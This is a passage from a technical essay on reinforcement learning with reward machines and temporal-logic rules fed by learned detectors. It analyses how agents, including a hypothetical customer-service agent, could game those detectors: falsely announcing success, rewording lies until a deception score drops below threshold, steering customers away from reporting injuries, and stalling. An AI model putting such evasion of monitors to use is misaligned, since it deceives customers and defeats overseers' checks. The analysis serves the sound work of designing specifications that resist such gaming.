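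False reports of success are common in practice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announce a completed task when the state of the environment shows that they failed. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, agents did this in 3 to 48 percent of their failures, depending on the domain. No language-model judge scored above 0.65 at detecting these false reports, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while simple word-frequency classifiers reached 0.83. The study measured only detection, but an agent trained on F(resolved) with one of those judges could be rewarded for these closing messages.

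G(not h) has the opposite effect, because the detector can catch the violation at every harmful step. With a true positive rate of 90 percent and independent errors, three harmful steps all go undetected with probability 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a single step. The clause therefore favours violations that need only one step. If one lie is enough to mislead a customer, then at the earlier success rates (95 percent for misleading replies, 70 percent for honest ones) lying earns more reward than honesty when the detector catches fewer than 26 percent of such lies. If misleading the customer takes three lies, that threshold falls to 10 percent.

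Long conversations also hurt honest agents under G, because a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step rejects 63 percent of harmless 100-step conversations. In the full specification, these false alarms discourage stalling. If all three of the shop's detectors have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an agent that stalls without limit ends up in "accepted" about a third of the time and in "rejected" otherwise. The agent would do better to close early, because the harm and deception detectors can't raise alarms after a conversation ends at a false "resolved".

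The "until" operator adds an error that switches off a prohibition. Under the formula (not ship) U paid, one false report of payment satisfies the clause, and the shop can then ship unpaid goods for the rest of the episode.

### "Whenever p, eventually q"

Suppose the shop adds the rule G(injury → F review), which requires that a human eventually review the case whenever a customer reports an injury. An agent that never arranges a review can still pass if the detector misses the report or later detects a review that did not happen. With a true positive rate of 90 percent for "injury", a false positive rate of 1 percent per step for "review" and 50 steps in which a review could count, the agent passes 10 percent of the time because of a missed report and another 36 percent because of a falsely detected review.

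Repetition helps against only one of these errors. If a customer mentions the injury three times, the chance that the detector misses every mention falls to 0.1 percent, but a single false detection of "review" after the last mention counts as the response to all three.

These counts assume that a program applies the temporal operators and the detectors only supply labels. Alamdari and colleagues also had language models judge temporal constraints directly. Accuracy fell as the gap between the relevant events grew and as the number of constraints rose from 1 to 20. A judge asked about the whole conversation might overlook an unanswered injury report because forty messages came after it, and training would then reward the policy for delaying.

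An agent can also satisfy the rule without any detector error by making sure that p never happens. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, tested this with exact labels in small simulated worlds. In a taxi task, a maintenance warning obliged the driver to visit a certain location later. Every learned policy avoided the warning, so none had to make the visit. In a second task, two equally good routes led to the goal, but one triggered an obligation to reset something. In 44 of 50 runs, agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula left the obligation untriggered more often than comparable policies did. Agents also rewarded for getting closer to satisfaction tended to trigger it more often than comparable policies did.

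Researchers in formal verification call this a vacuous pass. Gurfinkel and Chechik cite IBM researchers who found that about 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design. In the shop, the agent might steer customers away from describing injuries. That would count as success in both the perceived and the actual return, so the fault lies in the specification. But the detectors' labels would look the same if customers were reporting injuries and the detector missed every report, so someone has to read the conversations to tell the two cases apart.

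### When the same error keeps coming back

The semantics determine the kind and number of errors in the table. The probabilities also depend on the assumption that each reading errs independently, and only measurement can show whether a given detector meets it. Badithela and colleagues make the same assumption. Their classifier draws a fresh label at every step even though the car is looking at the same object, so long runs of one mistake look very rare. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, treats the problem explicitly. The hazard it describes comes from a sequence of single-frame errors, in which repeated mistakes about an oncoming car's position produce a wrong speed estimate and then a dangerous left turn. The paper therefore requires a separate link between the probability of a single-frame error and the probability of a hazardous sequence, which can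 change with driving conditions.

The earlier difference between random errors and errors that follow a pattern matters more for some formulas than for others. The next table covers the extreme case, in which a detector always errs in some kinds of conversation and never in others.

| Rule and average error rate | Independent errors | Errors tied to the kind of conversation, policy unchanged | The same errors, after the policy has moved to those conversations |
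|---|---|---|---|
| F(p) over 100 steps, 1% false positives | 63% | 1% | 100% |
| p at three steps in a row, within 100 steps, 1% false positives | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| G(not h) with three harmful steps, 10% false negatives | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |

Requiring three detections in a row filters out random noise very well but does nothing against a persistent blind spot, because the second and third readings repeat the first. An agent that counts repeated readings as independent evidence becomes overconfident for the same reason. A developer testing before training would also measure the rates in the middle column, which look reassuring for F(p) because false accepts fall from 63 percent to 1 percent. As with the missed style of lie, it would take an experiment to find out whether training then moves the policy into the situation in the last column.

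The effect of requiring repeated reports depends on which label must repeat. Requiring three reports of "resolved" makes false accepts harder, but it also withholds acceptance from honest agents whose success the detector reports only once. Requiring three reports of "harm" before the machine rejects would let any single harmful message through, even with a perfect detector. A limit on the share of flagged messages in a rolling window would be more flexible, but plain temporal logic has no arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that such rules need a finite encoding or a richer logic. It also describes TemporalGuard, a monitor that turns chat messages into propositions and checks temporal safety rules over them, so these choices already arise for conversational systems.

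### What the machine remembers

In a reward machine, a misreading affects later states. In one task from Li and colleagues, the agent must visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. If the classifier wrongly reports the red triangle at the start, the machine advances and then counts the task as complete once the other two are read correctly. A false negative is easier to correct, since the agent can usually return to the red triangle.

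A detector error becomes permanent if it puts the machine in a state it cannot leave. After one false "resolved", the shop's machine stays in "accepted", even if the customer writes a minute later that nothing has arrived. After a false alarm, it stays in "rejected", and if the conversation continues, all later messages earn 0, whether honest or harmful. If the rule checked only whether the complaint was resolved at the last step, there would be one chance for a detector error instead of a hundred, provided the agent could not choose when to stop.

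Memory can also let one error earn many rewards. Suppose the shop gave a reward of 1 for every request handled after the customer's identity had been verified. One false "verified" reading at the start would then produce 50 undeserved rewards over the next 50 requests, even if every later reading were correct.

Developers can find some of these places mechanically. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) translate a formula into an automaton like the ones above and look for states from which no path leads to acceptance. At each stage of the task, the agent must avoid the conditions that trigger transitions into those states. If a learned detector fails to notice that such a condition has been met, the agent can still reach acceptance.

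### Several detectors at once

"Always" is a conjunction over steps and "eventually" is a disjunction over steps, which explains the counts above. The same logic applies across detectors. A false conjunction passes only if the detectors err on every false part. A message that is both harmful and deceptive therefore has to get past both detectors, and if each independently misses 10 percent, 1 percent of such messages get through. A lie that harms nobody only has to get past the deception detector, so the harm clause adds no protection against it.

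An agent can falsely satisfy a disjunction by fooling only its weakest detector. Suppose the shop counts a complaint as resolved if the agent has refunded the customer, replaced the product or explained the problem satisfactorily. Payment logs show refunds and warehouse records show replacements, but a language model has to judge the explanations. The agent can therefore get a complaint wrongly counted as resolved by giving a poor explanation that the model accepts.

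Negation swaps the two cases, which matters when developers define a violation. If a specification uses a separate detector for each of the three conditions in Sahbane and colleagues' definition of deception, it catches a lie only when all three detectors fire. If each detector correctly fires 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the specification catches 73 percent of lies. A more careful definition of a violation can therefore leave more ways to evade detection.

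Independence is doubtful again when developers build several detectors on one language model, since a phrase that misleads the model about harm may mislead it about deception too. If two detectors each miss a share m of violations and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss with probability

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

For m = 0.1, the probability that both detectors miss is 1 percent when ρ = 0, 5.5 percent when ρ = 0.5, and 10 percent when ρ = 1, where the second detector adds nothing. The formula follows from basic probability, but ρ has to be estimated from data, preferably from the trained agent, because training favours messages that both detectors miss.

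### Graded scores

Yes-or-no rewards don't measure how close an agent came to success. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, replaces each truth value with a number called robustness. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains that a positive value means the formula holds, and its size is the margin. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines signal temporal logic with reward machines, taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". "Always" becomes a minimum over time steps, and "eventually" becomes a maximum.

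With learned detectors, the natural margin is the distance between a score and its threshold. Let ĥ, d̂ and r̂ be the scores for harm, deception and resolution at step t, each with a threshold of 0.5. The shop's specification becomes

$$\rho=\min\Big\{\min_t(0.5-\hat h_t),\;\min_t(0.5-\hat d_t),\;\max_t(\hat r_t-0.5)\Big\}$$

Suppose the highest harm score in a conversation is 0.1, the highest resolution score is 0.9, and one lie has a deception score of 0.7. The margins are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, respectively, so ρ = −0.2. If the agent rewords the lie and its score drops to 0.6, ρ rises to −0.1. If the score drops to 0.45, the conversation passes. A yes-or-no reward would stay at 0 until the score crossed the threshold, but the graded reward increases with each step towards it. Telling the truth would also raise ρ, and the formula doesn't favour it over rewording the lie. Experiments are needed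 to find out which one an agent learns.

The optimization pressure also falls on one score at a time. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out that a minimum passes a gradient only to its lowest input and a maximum only to its highest, and proves that any combination of such functions also passes a gradient to only one input. In the example, only the score of the most suspicious message affects the result until another margin becomes the smallest, so small changes to the harm and resolution scores have no effect.

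For "if p then q", the graded reward can favour hiding p. One common formula gives the implication a truth value of 1 − a + ac, where a is the score for p and c the score for q. If a = 0.2 and c = 0.1, a small decrease in a raises the value 4.5 times as much as an equal increase in c. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) finds that most of the gradient can go to lowering the score for p. The paper studies a classifier that learns from logical rules, so training changes how it scores p and q. In the shop, the classifier is fixed and the agent changes its behaviour instead, but the formula still rewards it more for making an injury report look like something else than for starting on a review.

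Developers often smooth the maximum to make it easier to optimize. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual replacement,

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\beta x_i}$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most (ln n)/β. That is a lot for long episodes. With β = 10 and 100 steps, a conversation whose resolution margin is −0.2 at every step gets a smoothed value of +0.26, although no step ever reaches the threshold. A conversation with one real resolution at +0.2 and −0.4 everywhere else gets 0.22. Smoothing can therefore reward stalling even when the detector never gives a false "resolved". The matching formula for the minimum errs downwards, so it makes "always" stricter.

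Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, also warn that maximizing expected robustness across episodes can favour policies that score very well on a few runs but often violate the specification. For example, a policy with a margin of 0.9 in 30 percent of conversations and −0.1 in the rest averages 0.2, twice as much as one that always passes with a margin of 0.1.

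Bozkurt and colleagues instead convert each score into a probability that its proposition holds and reward the probability that the machine is in an accepting state. They multiply the probabilities of different propositions, which treats their errors as independent. Detectors built on one model would therefore make the result look more certain than it is. They prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1. When the scores come from learned detectors, that guarantee covers only the specification as evaluated with those scores.

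## Agents that act on uncertain propositions

Treating detector readings as independent can mislead an agent even when the detectors don't affect its reward. If human reviewers score every training conversation in the shop correctly, the agent must still rely on the detectors' labels alone to determine, during a conversation, whether the complaint is resolved or a human review is outstanding. If the labels are wrong, it may close a case too early or keep working on a problem that no longer exists.

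### True rewards and a hidden machine state

Li and colleagues call this setting a Noisy Reward Machine Environment. In their example, a mining robot cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. They define the setting as a tuple ⟨E, R, L*, M⟩, where E is an environment without rewards that the agent may observe only in part, R is the reward machine, L* is the true labelling function and M is the detector. They call M an "abstraction model" because it may output any useful feature of the history, not only propositions. L* supplies the rewards during training. After training, the agent has only its observations and the outputs of M.

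This problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state. The full state is the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state, and the agent never observes u. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves from s to s′ as usual, and the machine moves from u to δᵤ(u, L*(s, a, s′)). The detector M isn't part of the POMDP, because an ideal learner could compute M's outputs from the history. Swapping one detector for another therefore leaves the best policy unchanged.

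Losing access to the true labelling function L* can change how well an agent can do, but only when the agent observes just part of the state. An agent that observes the full state could in principle work out every label. Li and colleagues give an example of partial observation in which a hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays fixed, and each correct guess earns a reward of 1. An agent with no useful observations is right half the time on average. If it also sees a true label after its first guess, it knows the state from then on.

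### Three ways to track the machine

An agent could try to learn from the raw history with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. Li and colleagues instead use a separate module to estimate the machine state, and give that estimate to the policy as an extra input. They compare three such modules.

The first, Naive, takes yes-or-no labels from the detector and runs the machine on them as if they were correct:

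$$\hat u_t=\delta_u\big(\hat u_{t-1},M(h_t)\big)$$

It keeps a single guess, with no record of how doubtful the labels were, and a wrong guess carries over into later steps.

Independent Belief Updating, or IBU, keeps a belief b, which gives each machine state a probability. Its detector gives a probability M(h_t)[σ] to every possible set σ of true propositions, and the update adds up all the ways of reaching state u:

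$$b_t(u)=\sum_{u'\in U}\;\sum_{\sigma\subseteq P}\mathbf 1\big[\delta_u(u',\sigma)=u\big]\;b_{t-1}(u')\;M(h_t)[\sigma]$$

The factor in bold is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the old belief by the new reading treats the two as unrelated, even if both come from looking at the same object.

Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) uses a detector that outputs the belief directly, so that b_t = M(h_t). In most of the experiments, the detector is a recurrent network trained on histories paired with true machine states. From these it can learn that ten readings of one object count only once.

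Li and colleagues call a module consistent if, with some ideal detector, it would output the correct probability of each machine state given any history.

| Module | Output of its detector | Consistent when the agent observes the full state | Consistent when it observes only part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | One set of propositions | Yes | No |
| IBU | A probability for each set of propositions | Yes | No |
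| TDM | A probability for each machine state | Yes | Yes |

Naive fails under partial observation because it can't express an even split between two machine states. IBU also fails, though less obviously. Suppose a hidden condition holds either throughout the episode or never, and the machine moves permanently to u₁ once the condition holds. After one uninformative observation, the correct belief in u₁ is 0.5. The next observation shows that the condition never held, so the correct belief drops to 0. IBU cannot lower its belief in u₁, because no label moves probability out of a state that the machine cannot leave.

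Consistency is a weak guarantee because it assumes an ideal detector. In the mining task, the robot observes its full state, yet Naive and IBU fail because the detector is wrong about some cells.

### Digging in the same place

The robot gets a reward of 1 for digging up gold and delivering it to a depot, and loses 0.02 for every move. Four cells contain gold, and two others, closer to the depot, contain worthless pyrite.

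Suppose the detector gives a cell a 0.3 chance of containing gold. After one dig there, IBU's belief that the robot has gold is 0.3. After a second dig it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it is

$$1-0.7^k$$

which reaches 0.97 at the tenth dig. The correct figure stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. The trained IBU agent did what this arithmetic suggests and dug repeatedly in the same cells before heading for the depot.

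Naive rounds the 0.6 chance of gold at one pyrite cell up to certainty. The agent should have learned from the true rewards to dig elsewhere, but it typically dug there anyway and went straight to the depot. Q-learning, the algorithm in this experiment, probably contributes because it values an action partly by the estimated value of the situation it leads to. After digging up pyrite, the Naive agent is in the situation "has gold", whose estimated value comes partly from trips on which it really had gold.

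In the mine, TDM updates the belief only on the first dig in each cell. This agent dug in several cells before delivering, which is a sensible hedge against a detector that may be wrong about any one of them.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, varied the size of the detector's errors in the mine. Rounding each probability at 0.5 worked well while the errors were small and failed as soon as one cell's probability fell on the wrong side of 0.5. IBU did poorly overall, usually because the agent kept digging in one square. An update that counted each square only once did much better with the same faulty detector, so IBU's poor performance came largely from how the agent combined the readings.

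### The junction and the kitchen

In a second environment, Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to fetch a package and bring it home. It receives a reward of 1 for each of these two stages. If it crosses the junction on red, it receives a penalty, but only once it gets home. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it enters the junction in reverse. Even an ideal detector can then use only how often the light is red, which tends to be less than half the time. Naive rounds this down to "no violation". The trained Naive agent often reversed through the junction, whatever the colour of the light, to get to the package faster. The IBU and TDM agents, whose beliefs still allowed for a violation, faced the junction and waited for green.

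In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer and earns 1 for leaving the house once three chores are done. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the robot can't check without going in. Opening the kitchen door costs 0.05, and so does each chore. IBU counts a fresh 1/3 chance at every step outside, so its belief that a given chore is done rises as

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^t$$

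The belief for each chore is 0.56 after two steps and 0.98 after ten. For all three chores together, the belief after ten steps is 0.95, while the correct probability is 1/27, or less than 4 percent. The trained agent wandered around outside and left the chores undone.

The Naive agent also had a wrong belief about the kitchen, but it cleaned the kitchen properly because it rounded 1/3 down to "not done" and went in, where it could see what needed doing. The same rounding was dangerous at the junction and useful in the kitchen because the two propositions have opposite polarity. A false negative on "ran a red light", which counts against the agent, removes a reason for caution, while a false negative on "chore done", which counts in its favour, gives it more work. An agent in the shop that rounds doubtful labels down would likewise tend to overlook its own possible lies, but also to double-check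 whether a refund had arrived.

Outdated detectors cannot explain these failures. Li and colleagues first trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour per environment. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they then continued training them on the agent's own data to rule out a mismatch between training data and behaviour. The missed style of lie in the shop example is a different problem, because there the detector fails to use evidence that is present in the words, whereas the camera at the junction never records the evidence.

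TDM performed well in all four environments and came close to an agent with access to L*. Recurrent agents that ignored the structure of the reward machine made little progress in the three larger environments. But TDM must be trained on histories labelled with the true machine states for the particular task, and some transitions may be too rare to learn from. In the shop, TDM would need enough correctly labelled conversations in which the agent had already harmed someone.

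### Mistaken beliefs and undeserved rewards

The 2022 paper by Li and colleagues concludes that simpler methods tend to "exploit errors in their own model". The agents received true rewards, so "exploit" here does not mean that detector errors increased their reward. The kitchen robot, for example, received no reward for staying outside. These experiments therefore show that detector errors can make an agent ineffective or unsafe by corrupting its memory of the task. They are not evidence that training finds behaviour with a high perceived return and a low actual one.

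A small change to the reward would reinforce the kitchen robot's mistake. Suppose that when the robot left the house, its reward was the probability it assigned to all chores being done, instead of the true reward. If it left after ten steps in the foyer, it would receive about 0.95. Cleaning properly would yield about 0.85 on average, after subtracting the penalties for the door and an average of two chores. IBU's arithmetic error would then give the robot a reason to stay out of the kitchen, and better training would only make it do so more reliably.

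True rewards can also teach an agent to avoid situations in which its detector is unreliable. In the fourth environment, Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to read the name of a colour, touch the pillar of that colour and then enter a portal. The detectors are least certain near the distance at which a pillar starts to count as touched. On recordings of random driving, only TDM tracked the machine state accurately, yet agents learned to do the task well with any of the three modules. Li and colleagues believe that the agents compensated by driving closer to the pillar, where the reading was clearer. A correct reading helps an agent with true rewards to choose its next move. If the reward came from the detector instead, the agent would benefit from any favourable reading, even an incorrect one.

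Li and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose model could replace a specially trained detector. They rendered Traffic Light as images and asked GPT-4o, without training it on the task, for the colour of the cell containing the agent's marker. They fed its answers for 100 recorded episodes of random driving to Naive and IBU. The resulting estimates of the machine state were nearly as accurate as those from a detector trained on true labels, and much better than those from an untrained network. The episodes were fixed in advance, so no agent could adapt to GPT-4o's mistakes. Identifying the colour of a square is also far easier than judging whether a customer was deceived.

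### Learning the machine itself from noisy labels

In the methods discussed so far, developers supply the reward machine. Parac and colleagues' Prob-IRM instead learns the machine from noisy labels while the agent learns to act. The agent receives a noise-free signal of when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, as it might if a human supervisor judged each outcome. It must learn which events lead to success, and in what order.

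The method first turns each sensor reading into a probability with Bayes' rule. If a proposition is true a share p of the time, and its sensor has a true positive rate s and a false positive rate f, then

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{detected})=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

A grid of 108 cells has two coffee machines, and the agent's coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor detects coffee, the posterior belief that coffee is present is only 0.65, because most cells have none and false alarms make up about a third of all detections. For a proposition that is true at one step in a thousand, as serious harm might be, a detection by an equally accurate sensor would give a posterior belief of only 0.09.

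An episode is then a sequence of probabilities, from which Prob-IRM samples ten definite versions by drawing each proposition as true or false at each step. It passes these to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. ILASP looks for a machine that accepts the successful episodes, rejects the failed ones and leaves the unfinished ones undecided. Each example has a weight, which is higher if sampling produced it often or if few examples share its outcome. ILASP minimizes

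$$\text{length of the machine's rules}+\text{total weight of the examples it gets wrong}$$

This lets it ignore an outlier reading instead of adding states to explain it. When the agent's beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the known outcomes, Prob-IRM learns a new machine.

Within an episode, the agent tracks its place in the learned machine with IBU. Its reward also comes from that belief, unlike in the experiments of Li and colleagues. With u_A as the accepting state and u_R as the rejecting state, the reward for a step is

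$$r_t=\big[b_t(u_A)-b_{t-1}(u_A)\big]-\big[b_t(u_R)-b_{t-1}(u_R)\big]$$

In Prob-IRM, the true outcomes help determine the reward machine, but the noisy labels determine the reward at each step. The true outcomes therefore protect the agent to some extent, but it is still partly exposed in the same way as an agent whose reward comes from detectors.

Rewards for success alone would be rare, so Prob-IRM adds a reward for apparent progress. It gives each machine state a potential Φ(u), equal to the number of machine states minus the shortest distance to u_A. The additional reward is

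$$\gamma\sum_{u}b_t(u)\,\Phi(u)-\sum_{u}b_{t-1}(u)\,\Phi(u)$$

For example, suppose an agent is certain of a state with potential 3, then comes to consider states with potentials 3 and 4 equally likely. With γ = 0.9, it receives a reward of 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. This standard technique, called potential-based shaping, speeds up learning without changing which policies are optimal for the underlying reward.

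Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM with posterior beliefs of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, mostly with noise only on the sensor for the first required event. When the task was to deliver coffee, or coffee and mail, Prob-IRM performed about as well as an agent with a handwritten machine at every noise level, though it took longer to learn. When the task was to visit four locations in order, it did well at 1.0 and 0.9 but less well at 0.8, because of one particularly difficult set of maps. It also solved three tasks with moving coloured balls at all three levels. An older method that treats every label as correct did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it.

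At 0.8, agents learned sequences of up to three locations well, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. ILASP needs enough successful episodes without labelling errors to find the right reward machine, and these become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), which presented the first version of the method, went further and tested a posterior of 0.5. With noise on all the sensors, training at that level did not finish within 24 hours, and about 0.75 was the practical limit. In that version, progress rewards helped more as noise increased. This pattern did not appear in the 2026 experiments, possibly because the agents collected more episodes before learning their first machine.

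In the newer paper, the learned machine surprisingly outperformed the correct handwritten one on the coffee task when all three sensors were noisy. Under the handwritten machine, every step added a small probability that the agent had already found both the coffee and the office. These probabilities accumulated until the episode ended early, much as false positives accumulate under "eventually". The learned machine slowed this accumulation. A specification that is correct for true labels may therefore be a poor choice for noisy ones, although nobody deliberately tampered with the labels in these tests.

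Prob-IRM also inherits IBU's overconfidence. In an example from Parac and colleagues, an agent stays at one cell while the coffee sensor repeats the same reading, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 with no new information. They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments, but the reward formula still gives the agent a reason to wait. If the office sensor is perfect, two idle steps raise the eventual reward from 0.65 to about 0.94, after discounting at 0.99 per step. Waiting is harmless if the coffee is there, but a persistent false reading at an empty cell would raise the reward just as much.

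*RM-VLM*, the newer method of Parac, Ardon and colleagues, prevents some false progress by building known preconditions into the machine. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer cannot complete the task on its own. Prob-IRM relies on the known outcomes of its episodes and searches for a new machine when beliefs differ too much from those outcomes. An agent trained with no true signal would lack that check.

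## Agents rewarded only through learned propositions

The agents in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* have no such check, because all their rewards come from learned models. Li and colleagues score the trained agents with the true labels, so that perceived and actual return can be compared directly.

### From labelled recordings to a trained agent

Li and colleagues wrote L* by hand for their simulators, though human annotators could also label the recordings. L-hat is a neural network trained to predict those labels from the state of the environment. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent's policy from scratch on the machine's rewards. The final scoring uses fresh episodes.

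The detectors aren't specific to any task, so a developer can write a new reward machine over the same propositions and train an agent on it without collecting new labels.

GeoGrid, one of the two test environments, is an 8 × 8 grid with a triangle and a circle in each of three colours, placed at random. Its five propositions give the colour and shape of the object in the agent's cell. The recordings consist of 5,000 episodes of 100 random moves each. In DrawerWorld, the other environment, a simulated robot arm handles two drawers and three boxes. Eleven propositions cover which drawers are open, which boxes the arm is holding and which box is in which drawer. Li and colleagues steered the arm by hand through 350 episodes and, apart from accidental bumps, never handled more than one box in an episode.

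| Task | Return in the recordings, mean (best) | Actual return, learned propositions | Actual return, one reward model for whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: visit the red, green and blue triangles in order | 0.04 (1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Loop: repeat that sequence as often as possible | 0.04 (3) | 5.36 | 0 |
| Logic: visit all six objects, colour by colour in a fixed order | 0.00 (1) | 0.94 | 0 |
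| Safety: visit one object of each colour in order, avoiding triangles | −0.84 (1) | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Lift-Red-Box: hold the red box up as long as possible | 41.7 (736) | 1,538 | 0 |
| Show-Green-Box: find the green box, in a closed drawer if necessary, and lift it | 0.22 (1) | 0.61 | 0 |

The highest possible return is 1 in every task except Loop and Lift-Red-Box, where it is unknown. Another DrawerWorld task was to pick up all three boxes in turn. No recording contains a successful attempt, but the agents trained on learned propositions outperformed the best recording.

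### Where the two returns came apart

Li and colleagues also plotted the perceived and actual returns during training. In GeoGrid, the rewards from the learned propositions were nearly perfect. In every task in both environments, agents that increased their perceived return also increased their actual return.

This was not true of the method in the last column of the table, in which a single network predicts the rewards for each whole task directly from the history. The network was trained on the same recordings, with rewards computed from the true labels. In DrawerWorld, it gave its agents large rewards while their actual return stayed close to zero, so nearly all of the perceived return was undeserved.

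In GeoGrid, the same method failed in the opposite direction. Successes were so rare in the recordings that the network predicted almost no reward for anything, so the agents had little to learn from. Safety was an exception, because random play often runs into a triangle and earns −1, which gave the network many examples of the penalty. The agents apparently learned to avoid triangles but not to complete the task.

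The proposition detectors had many more positive examples to learn from. A recording in which the arm lifts only the blue box contains no example of lifting all three, but it has many examples of "holding the blue box". The network that predicts whole-task rewards must learn from rare successes and also learn to track earlier steps, while the reward machine tracks order and earlier steps exactly. The comparison is therefore strong evidence for labelling small propositions when data is scarce. It doesn't show whether proposition detectors resist exploitation better than a whole-task model of equal accuracy, because the two differed greatly in accuracy.

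### A second learned reward

In DrawerWorld, the rewards from the machine alone taught the agents nothing, because random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box. The agents succeeded only with an additional reward for progress, and its size also came from a network trained on the recordings. For each proposition, this network estimates how close the agent is to making it true or making it false. The method combines these estimates into a value for environment state s and machine state u:

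$$V(s,u)\approx\max_{u\to u'}\Big[V_{\varphi}(s)\,\big(r+\gamma\,v(u')\big)\Big]$$

Here φ is the condition for moving from u to u′, V_φ(s) is the estimated closeness to satisfying it, r is the reward for the move, and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state. For "a and b", the method takes the smaller of the two closeness estimates. Li and colleagues show that, even with exact estimates for a and b, this can overestimate the true value but never underestimate it. For example, an agent might be close to a red object and close to a blue one when no object is both red and blue.

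Potential-based shaping, as in Prob-IRM, would pay λ(γV′ − V) at each step, where V and V′ are the values before and after the action and λ is a weight. Li and colleagues left out the discount factor because this worked much better in their tests, at the cost of some theoretical guarantees. The difference is easy to see:

$$\lambda(V'-V)=\lambda(\gamma V'-V)+\lambda(1-\gamma)V'$$

The last term rewards the agent for being in a state that looks promising. If the agent stayed in a state of value V forever, these rewards would add up to λV after discounting. An agent could therefore collect reward by staying in states that the network estimates are close to success. The near-perfect actual returns in GeoGrid rule out serious damage there. Such damage is more plausible on Show-Green-Box, where the return was 0.61, though hard exploration could also explain that score.

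### Why these results may not extend to harm

The detectors' task was easy. A GeoGrid label depends only on where the agent is and what is in that cell. With 64 cells and seven possible contents (six objects or nothing), there are 448 combinations, and the recordings contain about half a million labelled steps. In DrawerWorld, the detectors received the positions of the boxes and the gripper as numbers rather than camera images. Li and colleagues also varied the starting positions of the drawers and boxes to cover more situations. The detectors may therefore have had few errors for the agent to exploit during training.

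The search was also limited, since GeoGrid agents choose among four actions and training lasted at most 20 million steps in either environment. The shop's agent, by contrast, starts as a fluent language model and can phrase a lie in countless ways, most of them absent from any labelled set.

The true labels are another difference. The same handwritten L* labelled the recordings and scored the finished agents, which is reasonable when the question is whether a drawer is open. If human reviewers labelled conversations for deception and later scored the agent, any lie that consistently fooled them would count as honest in both the labels and the scores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that propositions remain ambiguous even when the formal language is precise, and that a mismatch with human intent can lead to harmful behaviour.

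### Rewards for matching an instruction

Vision-language models can let developers avoid collecting labels for each environment. Some of these models score how well an image or video matches a sentence, and developers can use that score as a reward. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in three games in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. Their agents followed a list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder", and a pointer moved to the next instruction once the agent had collected enough reward for the current one. The pointer acts as a machine state, so an undeserved reward could also move it to the wrong instruction. Unlike the agents of Li and colleagues, these agents also received a true reward for reaching the final goal.

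The models wrongly gave high scores to recordings played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added and to pairs of tasks in the wrong order, even though training had included similarly altered examples as negatives. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, about 98 percent of the matches that the detectors accepted on test data were correct. But agents trained with two versions of the method scored 9.4 and 10.8, while agents with no instruction rewards scored 16.8. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to false positives, which were common when the agents behaved in ways unlike the test data. They also report that the instructions hindered the agents, because a player cannot rely on a fixed list when a zombie attacks. Even perfect detectors might therefore have lowered the score, so Crafter is weak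 evidence about the effect of false positives.

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner, simulated experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They read the player's position from the game and built reward models with known faults. All the agents in this table also received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states.

| Reward for following instructions | Agents that reached the exit | Area under the reward curve |
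|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Exact, in the right order | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for coming near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for later targets without the earlier ones | 16.7% | 0.051 |

A larger area means faster learning. The rewards for near misses encouraged agents to visit dead ends, since a player falling off a cliff can pass close enough to a target to collect a reward. Ignoring the order of the instructions did even more damage, because agents kept returning to the door for the last instruction's reward, although they needed a key to leave.

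This last failure can happen even when every label is correct. The agent was at the door, but it was rewarded for being there before it had the key. A reward machine prevents this by counting the door only after the agent has the key, provided the "has key" detector is right. The experiment therefore supports using a program to specify the order of events, even when a learned model supplies the labels.

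### Why false rewards did more damage than missing ones

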